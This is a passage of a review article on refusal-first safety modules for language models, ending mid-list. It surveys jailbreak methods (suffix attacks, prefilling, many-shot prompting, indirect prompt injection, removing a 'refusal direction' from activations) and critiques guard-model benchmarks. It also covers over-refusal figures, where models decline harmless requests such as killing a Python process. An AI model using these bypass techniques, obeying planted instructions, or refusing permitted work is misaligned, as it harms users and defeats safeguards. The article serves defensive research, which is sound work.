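# Refusal-first decision modules: deciding whether a language model should refuse before it writes

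## What it means to decide on refusal before writing

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that build chat systems on such models train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with weapons, malware or burglary. A refusal-first module is any component of the system, or any trained behaviour of the model itself, that decides, before the answer begins, whether to decline. Ordinary models have no separate decision step and generate refusals the same way as any other text, so someone who can influence the first few words of an answer can often get the rest. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Designers of refusal-first modules hope to stop jailbreaks more reliably than ordinary refusals do.

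### Four places to refuse

Suppose one person asks a chatbot for detailed instructions on breaking into someone's house, and another asks it how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The chatbot should decline the first request and answer the second. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) put the first request to Meta's model Llama 2 in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The phrase "kill a Python process" comes from *XSTest* (2023), a set of test prompts that includes many harmless ones that sound alarming.

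A system can first decide to refuse when it has only the prompt. A filter can check the text before the model gets it, or a small classifier can check the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing the prompt. At this point the model hasn't written anything harmful, and refusing saves the time it would take to write an answer. But the check has to work from the prompt alone. A crude filter can turn away a programmer because his harmless question contains the word "kill", and a burglar can disguise what he wants. In *SoK*, a survey of such safeguards, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) mention an attack that hides harmful content inside innocent-looking prompts and expect prompt checks to struggle with it.

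A system can also use the first words of the answer to decide whether to refuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the model begin a draft out of the user's sight and compares its opening with a list of known refusal phrases. If the draft keeps matching, the user gets that refusal; otherwise the system discards the draft and starts again. On prompts that the models went on to answer, the check added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time. It adds no protection when the model's own draft would have complied.

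The system can also refuse partway through an answer, using a streaming monitor that checks the text as it is written and can stop it. That text would contain break-in steps for the burglar's request and a harmless command for the programmer's. However, part of a harmful answer may appear on the screen before the monitor stops it.

Finally, a system can check the finished answer. Disguising the question helps an attacker less here, because a successful attack has to produce harmful text. However, the user has to wait for the whole answer to be written and then checked.

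Later checks have more to go on, but they did not clearly do better in the one direct comparison at hand. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested the same guard model (a separate classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe) in both positions. The guard cut successful attacks by 79.9% on average when it screened prompts, and by 70.8% when it screened finished exchanges. But screening prompts also lowered the models' score in a test of answer quality by 9.6%, compared with 6.8% for screening finished exchanges. The attack figures come from two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and from attacks that Luo and Han picked for their success against undefended models, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who knows the guard is there.

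### Why a model has no refusal step of its own

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the system picks one, and the pick becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next step. The same loop produces a recipe and a refusal. The formula with which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) computes the chance that a model refuses a prompt *x* makes this plain:

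$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{y \in S} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*S* is a list of refusal phrases, *y* is one of them, *T* is its length, and *y_t* is its token at position *t*. The formula multiplies the next-token probabilities along each phrase and adds up the results. None of its terms represents a decision. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), a study of models that decline too much, describes a single step at which the candidates include both words that begin a refusal and words that begin an answer, and the model tends towards the refusal even when the alternatives are good.

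The same prompt can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. Howard and colleagues measured this on seven open models. They first recorded which prompts each model refused when it always chose its most likely token. Then they sampled at a temperature of 2.0, which flattens the probabilities and makes unlikely tokens more common. On average, 91.9% of the refused prompts were refused again in a single sample. Over ten samples, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal. Some of those prompts were harmless, so these percentages don't measure how often the models gave harmful answers.

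Whether a model refuses depends mostly on the first words of its answer. In tests by Qi and colleagues, Llama 2's chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions. The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. Forcing its answers to start with the most effective refusal phrase cut that share to 2.1%, because the base model had already learned from ordinary text how a sentence continues after an apology. When the researchers instead started the chat version's answers with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful outputs rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

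*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) gives three reasons why training a model to refuse mainly changes the start of its answers. People put a "no" at the start of a reply, and the training examples copy them. Training also penalises a model for drifting far from its earlier behaviour, which favours small changes in few places. Early tokens influence everything after them, so changing them has the most effect. Qi and colleagues add that hardly any training examples show an assistant starting to help and then refusing, so the model gets little practice at doing this.

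In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) turn the third cause into a mathematical argument. Suppose that after some point in a refusal the base model gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε, with ε small. The gradient, which training uses to compute corrections, is then also small at those positions because there is almost nothing left to correct, so nearly all the learning happens at the opening. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is stronger than their measurements support. Probabilities climb steeply after the first few tokens, but the researchers argue that values around 0.5 count as high for open-ended prose, and they claim only a soft version of the assumption.

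### Three designs

A separate controller runs before the model and works on text. It receives the prompt and anything the system passes with it, such as retrieved documents or the user's role. Because it has no access to the model's internals, an operator can put it in front of any model, including one rented from another company. It adds a component to the system and some delay before the first word. Howard and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, added between 4.5% and 18.7% to the median response time and needed a second graphics processor, while a smaller guard model added 1.1% to 3.1%. The controller can also be a set of rules that takes a guard model's scores as input, as in the DeepRefusal controller of *Optimizing Safety Alignment and Jailbreak Defense for Large Language Models* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

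A gate on activations takes the internal values that the model computes anyway when it processes the prompt, turns them into one score, and refuses if the score passes a threshold. *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026), for example, feeds several signals from the model's activations, including their position along a "refusal direction", into a small set of decision trees. A gate of this kind adds little time (0.6% to 1.8% for the one that Howard and colleagues timed), but the operator needs access to the model's internals and has to train a new gate for every model. Goren and colleagues also concede that their gate depends heavily on how well the underlying model's safety training worked.

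With a trained behaviour, the model makes the decision itself. *ShallowDefend* (2026) teaches a model to write a short assessment and then a decision field before its response, and the field determines what follows. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) retrains the model while randomly removing the refusal direction, so that it learns to refuse without relying on that direction alone. (This method is also called DeepRefusal and is unrelated to the controller.) A trained behaviour can use everything the model has processed and needs no second program at run time, but it requires access to the weights and a round of training. An assessment also takes time to write, and it is still text that the model produces token by token. *ShallowDefend* reports that its training changed the model mostly around the assessment and the decision, and infers that the weak spot at the start of the answer has gone,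 but where training changed a model is only indirect evidence of what an attacker can do to it.

### Attacks, and the two meanings of "injection"

The same few kinds of attack recur in nearly every test.

- A **suffix attack** adds a machine-optimised string to the end of a harmful request. The optimiser usually searches for a string that makes an agreeable opening more probable, which is why Qi and colleagues count it among the attacks on the first few tokens.
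- In **prefix injection** the user tells the model to open its answer with words of agreement.
- **Prefilling** goes further and supplies those first words directly, as if the model had written them. It requires control over the start of the answer, which anyone running an open model has and some commercial interfaces have offered.
- **Many-shot prompting** fills a long prompt with dozens or hundreds of examples of an assistant breaking its rules, so that one more violation looks like the natural continuation.
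- **Indirect prompt injection** places instructions in a web page, document or tool result that a model processes while working for an honest user.

Any of these becomes an adaptive attack when the attacker builds it with knowledge of the defence under test.

Prefix injection and indirect prompt injection are different attacks. In prefix injection the user is the attacker and wants a harmful answer, while in indirect prompt injection the user is the victim. The planted instruction may ask for something that sounds ordinary, such as forwarding a file, so a gate trained to spot harmful requests may not flag it. The terms also overlap in the literature. Luo and Han, following the security organisation OWASP, treat jailbreaks as one form of prompt injection, yet they do not test instructions in outside content. A claim that a module "stops injection" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing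 who wrote the instruction and where it appeared.

Prefilling also affects the designs differently. If someone else writes the start of the response, a model that is supposed to open with an assessment may never write it, whereas a gate that scores the prompt has finished before the supplied words are used.

### How researchers count success

The **attack success rate** (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that a **judge** counts as successful. The judge can be a person, a model or a rule. Early judges were keyword lists and were often wrong. Luo and Han note that the language models now used as judges still count some failed attacks as successful and miss some that succeeded.

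The reported success rate depends on how researchers count repeated tries. Some average over all tries, while others count a harmful goal as achieved if any one of several tries succeeds. Luo and Han used the second rule when they sent plain harmful requests, with no attack, to the older model Vicuna. They recorded 58% success with five tries per goal and 98% with eighty.

Wang and colleagues treat the share of attack prompts that the safeguard lets through as a separate measure. For a safeguard that checks prompts, this share is usually higher than the attack success rate (ASR), because the model may still refuse a prompt that the safeguard lets through.

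Designers like to report reductions in ASR, which can be absolute or relative. If a module lowers the ASR from 60% to 15%, the **absolute reduction** is 45 percentage points. The **relative reduction** is the drop divided by the starting value, 45/60, or 75%. A fall from 4% to 1% is also a relative reduction of 75%, but an absolute reduction of only 3 points.

A module's **false positive rate** is the share of harmless prompts that it flags as harmful. **Over-refusal** is the refusal of a harmless request, often because it sounds harmful, and a model can do this without a module. In *OR-Bench* (2024), one early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49% of the harmless prompts and Claude 2.1 refused 73%, while newer models had lower rates. Adding modules can bring the problem back. In Luo and Han's tests, GPT-5.4-mini rejected none of the harmless XSTest prompts on its own, but 7.6% with their most protective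 stack of defences. Even at a false positive rate of 2%, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would turn away 20,000 of them.

Five test sets supply most of the prompts:

- **AdvBench** is an early collection of harmful goals, from 2023, in which later researchers found duplicates.
- **HarmBench** has 200 harmful goals in the version that Luo and Han used, and comes with a judge model that many other studies borrow.
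- **JailbreakBench** has 100 harmful goals, each with a harmless counterpart.
- **XSTest** has 250 safe prompts, written by hand as single sentences, and 200 unsafe ones that differ from them by small edits, so that "kill a person" stands against "kill a Python process".
- **OR-Bench** has 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories that models tend to refuse, a hard subset of about 1,000 that several of the strongest models rejected, and a separate set of toxic prompts.

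Designers use these sets for both training and testing. Goren and colleagues trained their gate on prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and XSTest, and ran their main tests on other collections. If a designer trains and tests a module on the same set, even with different prompts, the score measures only how well it handles familiar kinds of request.

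## A rule-based controller in front of the model, and its designers' test

Jiekai Wu and Shiyin Lin presented the DeepRefusal controller in November 2025, in *Optimizing Safety Alignment and Jailbreak Defense for Large Language Models*, and reported that attack success fell by 95%. The design is easy to follow, but the test is less clear, and the 95% figure does not match the paper's table of results.

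A fine-tuning method published two months before the controller is also called DeepRefusal, and Xie and colleagues claimed a reduction of "approximately 95%" for it too. When other researchers mention DeepRefusal, readers can usually tell which one they mean from the attacks they list. For example, a table of defences in *INSEP* (2026) lists prefilling and removal of the refusal direction among DeepRefusal's tests, so it refers to the fine-tuning method.

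### From scores to a decision

Suppose an employee asks an office assistant a question, and a search tool fetches two web pages. A guard model running in a separate process first scores the text for harm and passes on only its scores and flags. Wu and Lin set its thresholds to flag about 2% of harmless prompts.

The controller then extracts features from the request and whatever came with it. It counts the worked examples in the prompt to catch many-shot attacks. It looks for imperative verbs in the web pages and for mentions of "system prompts", the operator's standing instructions to the model. It also checks whether the pages come from approved domains, whether the search component's files still have the expected signature, and what role the user has. None of the listed features is specific to suffix attacks, so the controller probably relies mostly on the guard's scores to detect them.

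A logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the scores and features into a single risk score between 0 and 1. This score only "serves as a prior for rule evaluation", whereas a gate's score determines by itself whether the model refuses. Wu and Lin do not explain how the risk score affects which rule fires.

The controller checks its rules from most to least severe. Each rule is either mandatory or advisory. The mandatory rules cover criminal instructions, biological harm, malware and signs of prompt injection. If a mandatory rule fires, the controller stops checking and returns a prepared refusal with the rule's identifier and a short reason. If only advisory rules fire, it asks the user to clarify. If no rule fires, it passes the request to the model with a "tool contract" that limits the domains the model can visit, the number of tool calls it can make, the files it can write and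 the data it can send.

So the burglar from the previous section gets a refusal that cites the rule on criminal instructions, and the programmer gets an answer unless the guard wrongly flags the word "kill". An employee who asks for a summary of a page containing a planted command may also be refused, although he did nothing wrong. This is one reason refusal is often the wrong response to an injection.

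The tool contract is the only part that still helps when detection fails. If it forbids sending data and writing files, and the agent can't bypass it, then a single mistake by the guard can't let the agent do anything worse than read. However, the contract doesn't stop the model from writing harmful text, and an assistant that has to send emails can't work under such a contract.

The controller also logs the rule, thresholds, guard version and matching features for each decision. An auditor can use the log to work out why the system refused, which is much harder when the behaviour is trained into a model's weights. Wu and Lin put the delay at 8 to 12 milliseconds for a quick first check, about 30 for full detection and 10 to 20 for processing retrieved text. If these run one after another, the total is roughly 50 to 60 milliseconds.

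### Stripping instructions from retrieved text

A model receives the user's instructions and the text of a web page as one stream of tokens. Wu and Lin add a gateway to separate them. The gateway uses grammatical patterns and a word list to search each retrieved passage for imperatives and for phrases about the model's own instructions. It keeps matching passages visible as quotations and marks them as non-executable.

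A language model doesn't run text as a computer runs a program, so that mark is just more text and may not change what the model does. The patterns would presumably also catch recipes and user manuals, which are full of imperatives, and could miss a planted instruction worded as a statement. Wu and Lin report no separate test of either kind of error.

The gateway's other measures don't require it to recognise an instruction. It tags every passage with its origin and blocks tool calls that derive from untrusted sources, unless the domain is on the approved list. It also caps the number of results from any one source, so that an attacker with a single website can't dominate what the model reads. These measures seem sturdier to me, although it is unclear how the system determines whether a tool call derives from a particular passage when the model processes all the passages together.

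### The guard model as a prompt classifier

The controller depends heavily on the guard's scores. Wu and Lin say their guard is Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model described in a technical report by the team behind the Qwen language models (Qwen, 2025). They also mention training detectors on 120,000 examples, but don't explain how the detectors relate to the Qwen model.

Qwen3Guard-Gen takes a safety policy, a list of harm categories and a conversation, and returns a label (safe, controversial or unsafe) with a category. Qwen trained it on more than 1.19 million examples. Some came in pairs with similar wording, such as requests to make a bomb and to make a cake, so that the guard would not learn to flag the verb "make". The team trained stricter and more lenient models on one half of the data, had them label the other half, and marked examples as controversial where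 the models disagreed. An operator can treat controversial prompts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

The usual score for such a classifier is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of its flags that are correct and the share of harmful prompts that it flags. Qwen reports an average F1 of 90.0 across seven English prompt sets, using whichever mode did better on each set, compared with 87.0 for the best earlier guard in its table. An operator has to choose a mode without knowing the right labels. With one mode throughout, the average from the same table is about 86, slightly below the earlier guard's.

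The choice of mode can matter more than the choice of guard. Strict mode scores 91.4 on the Aegis test set and loose mode 76.0, but on ToxicChat strict mode scores 68.9 and loose mode 82.8. Qwen attributes such reversals to differing policies behind the test sets, and found the inconsistency more pronounced for prompts than for answers. The team guesses that some benchmark designers let borderline prompts pass because the model may well answer them safely, while others want them blocked. If that's right, any module that has to decide from the prompt alone faces this problem, and more training data won't solve it.

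### The test and its headline

Wu and Lin tested their system on 300,000 prompts: 100,000 many-shot prompts, 120,000 with indirect injections and 80,000 with adversarial suffixes. The injection prompts included poisoned documents, tampered search components, invisible control characters and instructions placed inside citations. The suffixes were meant to transfer across models. An attack counted as successful if any text or tool action broke a safety policy or a tool contract.

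The table gives the ASR for the model alone, the guard alone, the full system, and the full system with one part removed. "Federated training" means training the guard across several organisations without pooling their data. I calculated the last column, weighting each kind of attack by its number of prompts.

| Configuration | Many-shot | Indirect injection | Suffix | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
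| Model alone | 62% | 88% | 57% | 71.1% |
| Guard only | 31% | 42% | 29% | 34.9% |
| Full system | 4% | 6% | 5% | 5.1% |
| Without controller | 19% | 33% | 18% | 24.3% |
| Without gateway | 28% | 55% | 17% | 35.9% |
| Without federated training | 5% | 7% | 5% | 5.8% |

The relative reduction is 93.5% for many-shot attacks, 93.2% for indirect injections, 91.2% for suffixes and 92.9% over all prompts. Even if every entry were rounded in the way that most understates the effect, the largest reduction for any of the three attack types would be 94.4%, still below 95%.

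In the table, about 5% of attacks succeeded against the full system, so about 95% failed. That isn't the amount by which attack success fell, because 29% of attacks already failed against the model alone. I can't tell whether the headline figure came from this 95%.

### How much of the fall belongs to the controller

The preprint's abstract attributes the fall to DeepRefusal, its name for the controller, but the headline result covers the whole system. This matters more than the two-point discrepancy, which would hardly matter if the rest of the evidence were strong.

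Without the controller, the other parts lower the ASR from 71.1% to 24.3%. Adding the controller lowers it to 5.1%. The controller therefore accounts for 19 of the 66 points in the total drop, or 29%, and stops about four in five of the attacks that the other parts let through. If these figures hold up, its contribution is substantial, but much smaller than the headline result suggests.

The controller looks much worse when the system without the gateway is compared with the guard alone. These differ only in the controller and the federated training, which hardly affects the results. The system without the gateway let through 55% of injections, while the guard alone let through 42%. Over all prompts, the rates were about equal, at 35.9% and 34.9%. So without the gateway, the controller gave no benefit on average and appears to have made injections more successful.

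Wu and Lin call the gateway "decisive" for injections, since removing it raises the ASR from 6% to 55%, but they don't discuss why this result is worse than with the guard alone. One possible reason is that in the guard-only test the guard blocks every request it flags, whereas the controller may respond to the same flag with a clarifying question or even let the request through. The controller may also rely on the gateway's tags for some of its features, such as the origin of a passage. That would explain why the controller helps little without the gateway, but not why it does worse than the guard alone.

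The many-shot results are odd too. Wu and Lin credit the controller with most of the gain, but removing it raises the ASR from 4% to 19%, while removing the gateway raises it to 28%. The gateway works on retrieved text, and it isn't clear what retrieved text a many-shot prompt would contain. It is equally unclear for suffix attacks, where removing the gateway raises the ASR from 5% to 17%. Perhaps Wu and Lin delivered some of these attacks through documents, or perhaps the gateway does more than they describe.

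### What the preprint leaves out

The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it omits some basic facts about its test. Wu and Lin describe the model under attack only as "an instruction-tuned model with standard safety training", and they don't name the judge. Six configurations and 300,000 prompts make 1.8 million outcomes, so a program must have judged nearly all of them. If that program was a guard model similar to the one in the system, it may have missed the same harmful answers, which would make the reported ASR too low.

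They give no confidence intervals either, which could matter because the prompts may not be independent. The many-shot prompts are synthetic and the suffixes imitate published attacks, so most of the prompts may be variants of a few patterns. With 80,000 independent prompts, the sampling error on an ASR of 5% would be only about 0.15 percentage points either way. If most are variants, the real uncertainty is much larger, and even a test set this large gives little evidence of how the system would handle a new pattern.

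A more serious gap is that Wu and Lin report no test of an adaptive attack, though they acknowledge that an attacker could combine the three kinds of attack or paraphrase a request until it falls just below the guard's threshold. Their design may even help such an attacker, because each refusal includes the identifier of the rule that fired. The identifier is useful to auditors, but an attacker can also use it to work out what to change.

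Wu and Lin also didn't test over-refusal directly. The 2% false positive rate is a target for the guard on a validation set, and doesn't measure any false positives the controller's rules add. The only result on harmless tasks is a 0.9% loss of "benign utility", which they measured by exact matches or word overlap with reference answers. They don't name the tasks. If few of them sound alarming, the system could refuse most harmless questions that do, such as how to kill a process, with little effect on this score. They also don't report how often the system asked harmless users to clarify.

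### Figures that also appear in other work

The abstract contains several more numbers, and some of them match figures that other researchers obtained for something else.

Wu and Lin write that their guard blocks 66.7% of malicious prompts within the first 128 tokens. Qwen reports a similar figure for a different model and task. Its streaming monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream, was tested on 569 outputs that contained both reasoning and a final answer, and in which human annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence. The monitor detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 66.8% of cases. This figure measures how quickly a monitor detects harmful output, not the share of malicious prompts blocked before an answer begins.

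The guard's F1 of 83.9% also matches a figure from Qwen, this time for the right model. But that figure is the model's average for classifying English answers, again with the better mode for each test set. The corresponding figure for prompts is 90.0%.

The abstract also gives three compliance scores. "Our GPT-5 configuration" scored 78.98% on criteria from NIST, the US standards agency, and 67.16% under the EU AI Act, while a "default baseline configuration" scored 45.33% under the EU criteria. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the same three numbers in *AgenticEval*, the first two for GPT-5 and the third for DeepSeek-V3.1, another company's model. They tested the models without the DeepRefusal controller, on questions that AI agents had written from the regulations.

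Wu and Lin list neither of these works in their references, and their results section has no table of compliance scores. I can't tell from the matches how the numbers got into the abstract, but I would not count the 66.7%, the 83.9% or the compliance scores as measurements of this system without seeing the results behind them.

### A system that writes its own rules

The controller's rules change only when someone edits them. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) instead describes a system that learns new rules from its own failures. Its four "agents" are calls to a language model with different instructions. The first labels the form of the request, such as nested role-play, and retrieves up to two matching rules from a memory. The second, a policy decision agent, chooses between a hard refusal, a soft refusal and permission to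 answer. The third writes the reply. The fourth checks the reply and, if the attack succeeded, adds a rule against that form of attack.

Like the DeepRefusal controller, the policy decision agent decides whether to refuse before the answer begins. But both this agent and the one that writes the refusal are language models. For a hard refusal, the writing agent is instructed to open with a fixed apology and leave out code, commands and operational details. It could still fail to follow the instruction, whereas an attacker can't influence the text of a prepared refusal. The memory also starts out empty, and a request that triggers no rule goes through, so a new kind of attack has to succeed before the system can learn to stop it.

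Hu and Hooi tested the controller on AdvBench with four kinds of disguise, including nested fiction and requests hidden in code. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Without a defence, between 5.1% and 58.0% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the disguise. With the controller, between 0.1% and 3.5% succeeded, compared with 3.3% to 18.3% for AutoDefense, an earlier multi-agent defence.

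They also removed the policy decision and gave the model the retrieved rules only as reminders. Attack success rose substantially on both models they tried, because the models often complied despite the reminders. This is some direct evidence that a separate decision helps beyond telling the model the rule, though it comes from one kind of disguise and two small models.

The order of the prompts helped the system. Hu and Hooi sent the attacks one kind at a time, so a rule learned from an early prompt applied to everything that followed. On Gemini, attack success was near zero after the first 20 prompts. The reported ASR includes the early failures, but they count for less as the run of similar attacks gets longer. Real attackers would mix their methods. Hu and Hooi say the system withstood an adaptive attack but give no figures for it, and they did not test suffix attacks or indirect injections.

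The system makes about three times as many model calls as an undefended model and takes 1.43 times as long to respond. It also refuses more harmless requests as it learns. Of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, it refused 9 (3.6%) with an empty memory and 24 (9.6%) after learning from all four kinds of attack.

Hu and Hooi nevertheless claim in the abstract that over-refusal does not increase as the memory grows. They blame the rise on the agent that labels requests, which misclassified phrases such as "kill a process" as attacks, rather than on the memory's growth. I don't find this convincing, because a wrong label leads to a refusal only once the memory has filled up. An empty memory has no rules to trigger.

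## Whether the decision to refuse can be read before the first word

A gate on activations, the model's internal numbers, can work only if they contain information about refusal by the time the model has processed the prompt. Researchers look for a correlation by training a classifier to read this signal. To test for a cause, they change the activations and see whether the model refuses more or less often. They have found a signal in open models with both methods. However, they can most reliably read whether the request is harmful, and a model's activations can indicate that a request is harmful even when the model goes on to answer it.

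### Activations at the end of the prompt

Most chat models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. At each layer a token has a list of numbers called activations, with 1,536 numbers in one small Qwen model and 5,120 in a larger one. The layer updates this list partly through attention, which draws on the lists of earlier tokens but not later ones.

Most studies read the activations at the last token of the prompt, because the model computes the first word of its answer there. That token usually comes from the chat template, which adds a few tokens after the user's text to mark where the assistant's turn begins.

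A model's activations before the first word don't always determine whether it will refuse. They are the same each time the model processes the same prompt, but Howard and colleagues got both refusals and answers when they sampled repeatedly from one prompt. In those cases, the activations determined only how likely a refusal was.

### The refusal direction

Much of this work builds on a result that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations within each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

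$$r = \operatorname{mean}(a_{\text{harmful}}) - \operatorname{mean}(a_{\text{harmless}})$$

Here *a* is the list of activations at one layer and one template token after the instruction, and *r* is the vector from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. Each combination of layer and token gives a candidate vector. The researchers tested the candidates on separate prompts and chose as the refusal direction the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

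They then tested the direction *r* in two ways. First, they added *r* to the activations at one layer while the models processed harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Second, they removed the part along *r* from every activation, and models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely answered them. Both effects appeared in all 13 chat models, which came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters.

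Intervention gives much stronger evidence than a correlation, and some researchers now use it as a standard. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, withdrew its attempt to read refusal from activations because the researchers had chosen their probe by how well it fitted the data rather than by the effects of intervening.

However, Arditi and colleagues changed the activations at every token position, not only at the end of the prompt. Their tests show that refusal depends on *r*, but not that the decision is complete before the model starts writing. The tests also leave unclear what *r* represents. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and few of the harmless ones, so *r* could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two.

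Later work found other directions besides *r* with these effects. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, started from a random direction and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse and removing it made the model answer, with as little effect as possible on harmless prompts. They extended the search to cones, where each cone contains all the directions made by combining a few perpendicular directions in non-negative amounts. They found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, although more of the sampled directions had weak effects as the cones grew.

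Several directions could still belong to one mechanism. When the team removed one of two perpendicular directions, the other also weakened in later layers. They then looked for directions that barely affect each other at any layer, and found several that still influenced refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once suppressed refusal further. A gate that measures only *r* may therefore miss part of what drives refusal. But the team optimised every direction towards the same target answers, so they may not have found all the mechanisms or fully separated the ones they found.

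### What a probe predicts

In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to read refusal in advance. For every layer, they trained a linear probe, which turns a weighted sum of the layer's activations into a probability. They used about 5,000 prompts that a model should refuse and 5,000 that it should answer. To stop the probes from relying on writing style, they had a language model rewrite harmful requests in the style of harmless ones and vice versa. They also kept similar prompts together when they split the data, so that the test set would not contain near-copies of the training prompts.

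The best probe in the first half of each model classified 99.3% of test prompts correctly for Llama 3.2 3B, 99.2% for Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B and 99.5% for Qwen3.6-27B. Each made between 7 and 12 mistakes on about 1,500 prompts. The researchers warn that these figures are slightly optimistic because they picked the best layer using the same test set. This hardly matters, since many neighbouring layers did about as well.

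The labels are a bigger problem because they don't record what each of the three models did with each prompt. The researchers took the prompts from existing harmful and harmless datasets, then used another model to filter out supposedly harmful prompts that didn't lead to refusal. The removed prompts are the ones that would show whether a probe detects refusal or harm. The 99% therefore shows that the activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a particular model will refuse.

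Refusal is not the main purpose of one of the three models, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B. It is a smaller version of the guard model described in the previous section, so we would expect harm to be readable in it.

The probes were also right 88% to 89% of the time after the first layer, in models with 28 to 64 layers. A model has done little processing by then, so much of this accuracy probably comes from vocabulary and topic. Collu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can be accurate even if the model never uses the information the probe reads.

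### Recognising harm without refusing

To distinguish a model's representation of harm from its representation of refusal, researchers need harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared activations at the last token of the user's text with those at the last token of the template in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

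At the end of the user's text, harmful requests that got an answer still resembled other harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the end of the template, they resembled harmless requests that got an answer. Wrongly refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern. The template tokens seem to affect whether the model refuses a request it represents as harmful. Without them, Llama 3 refused 59% of AdvBench prompts instead of 96%, and the refusal rate fell less in the other two models.

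Zhao and colleagues then computed one direction for harm and another for refusal, and designed a test in which the two should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the right answer was "No", which also resembles a refusal. Pushing the activations along the harm direction flipped the answer to "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This difference suggests that the two directions represent different things. The results were similar in all three models.

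The team also reports that the two directions are nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, but this is weaker evidence. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found a similarly small overlap in another model and at first took it to mean that refusal relies on a feature separate from harm. Kwon withdrew that interpretation after a test that varied harm and alarming vocabulary independently.

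In that test, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all the harmful prompts, whether or not they contained alarming words. It also refused 59% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming, compared with 8% of ordinary harmless ones. Yet a harm probe gave the alarming but harmless prompts an average score of 0.23, against 0.98 for harmful prompts. So a model may represent a request to kill a Python process as harmless and still refuse it. The alarming words probably explain only part of the gap between 59% and 8%, because the harmless prompts containing them came from XSTest and the ordinary ones from a different dataset.

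*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) traced a link between separate representations of harm and refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of many features, with only a few active at once, so that each feature is easier to interpret. The researchers selected features that influenced refusal in seven categories of harm. Some appeared in every category and seemed to control refusal itself, while others appeared only in certain categories and seemed to represent particular harms, such as violence or drugs.

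Suppressing the harm features weakened the refusal features at a rate of 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for random features. It also lowered the probability that the answer would begin with "I", the usual first word of a refusal, by 0.71 and 0.37, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for random features. This suggests that harm features feed into refusal features. However, the researchers only considered features that resembled the refusal direction, so they may have missed harm features unrelated to refusal.

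Zhong and Li (2026) found in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that a direction for a compliant persona also controls refusal in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### Why prefilling works on a model that registers harm

Prefilling is a useful case because it leaves the prompt and its activations unchanged. A token's activations cannot depend on later tokens, so words placed at the start of the answer cannot affect the prompt's activations. Kwon points out that this follows from how transformers work and needs no experiment. Experiments were needed to find out whether the model had detected the harm and, if so, why it still complied.

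Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all 100 harmful requests normally, but only 3% of them when given an agreeable opening. The requests it now answered had an average harm score of 0.975, about the same as the 0.966 for requests it refused without the opening. Harmless requests scored 0.055. Kwon found the same pattern in three other small models, and in a 14-billion-parameter model whose refusals fell from 100% to 15%.

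Kwon then tried to restore refusal by replacing the activations at the start of the answer. Replacing them with the average for harmful prompts restored refusal completely. But so did the control, which used the average for harmless prompts, so the effect came from disrupting the answer and had nothing to do with harm.

Three other interventions did better than their controls:

- Adding the harm direction throughout the answer raised refusal to 48%, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size. In a follow-up, adding it only in the first half worked as well as adding it throughout (42% against 41%), while the second half gave 6% even at double strength.
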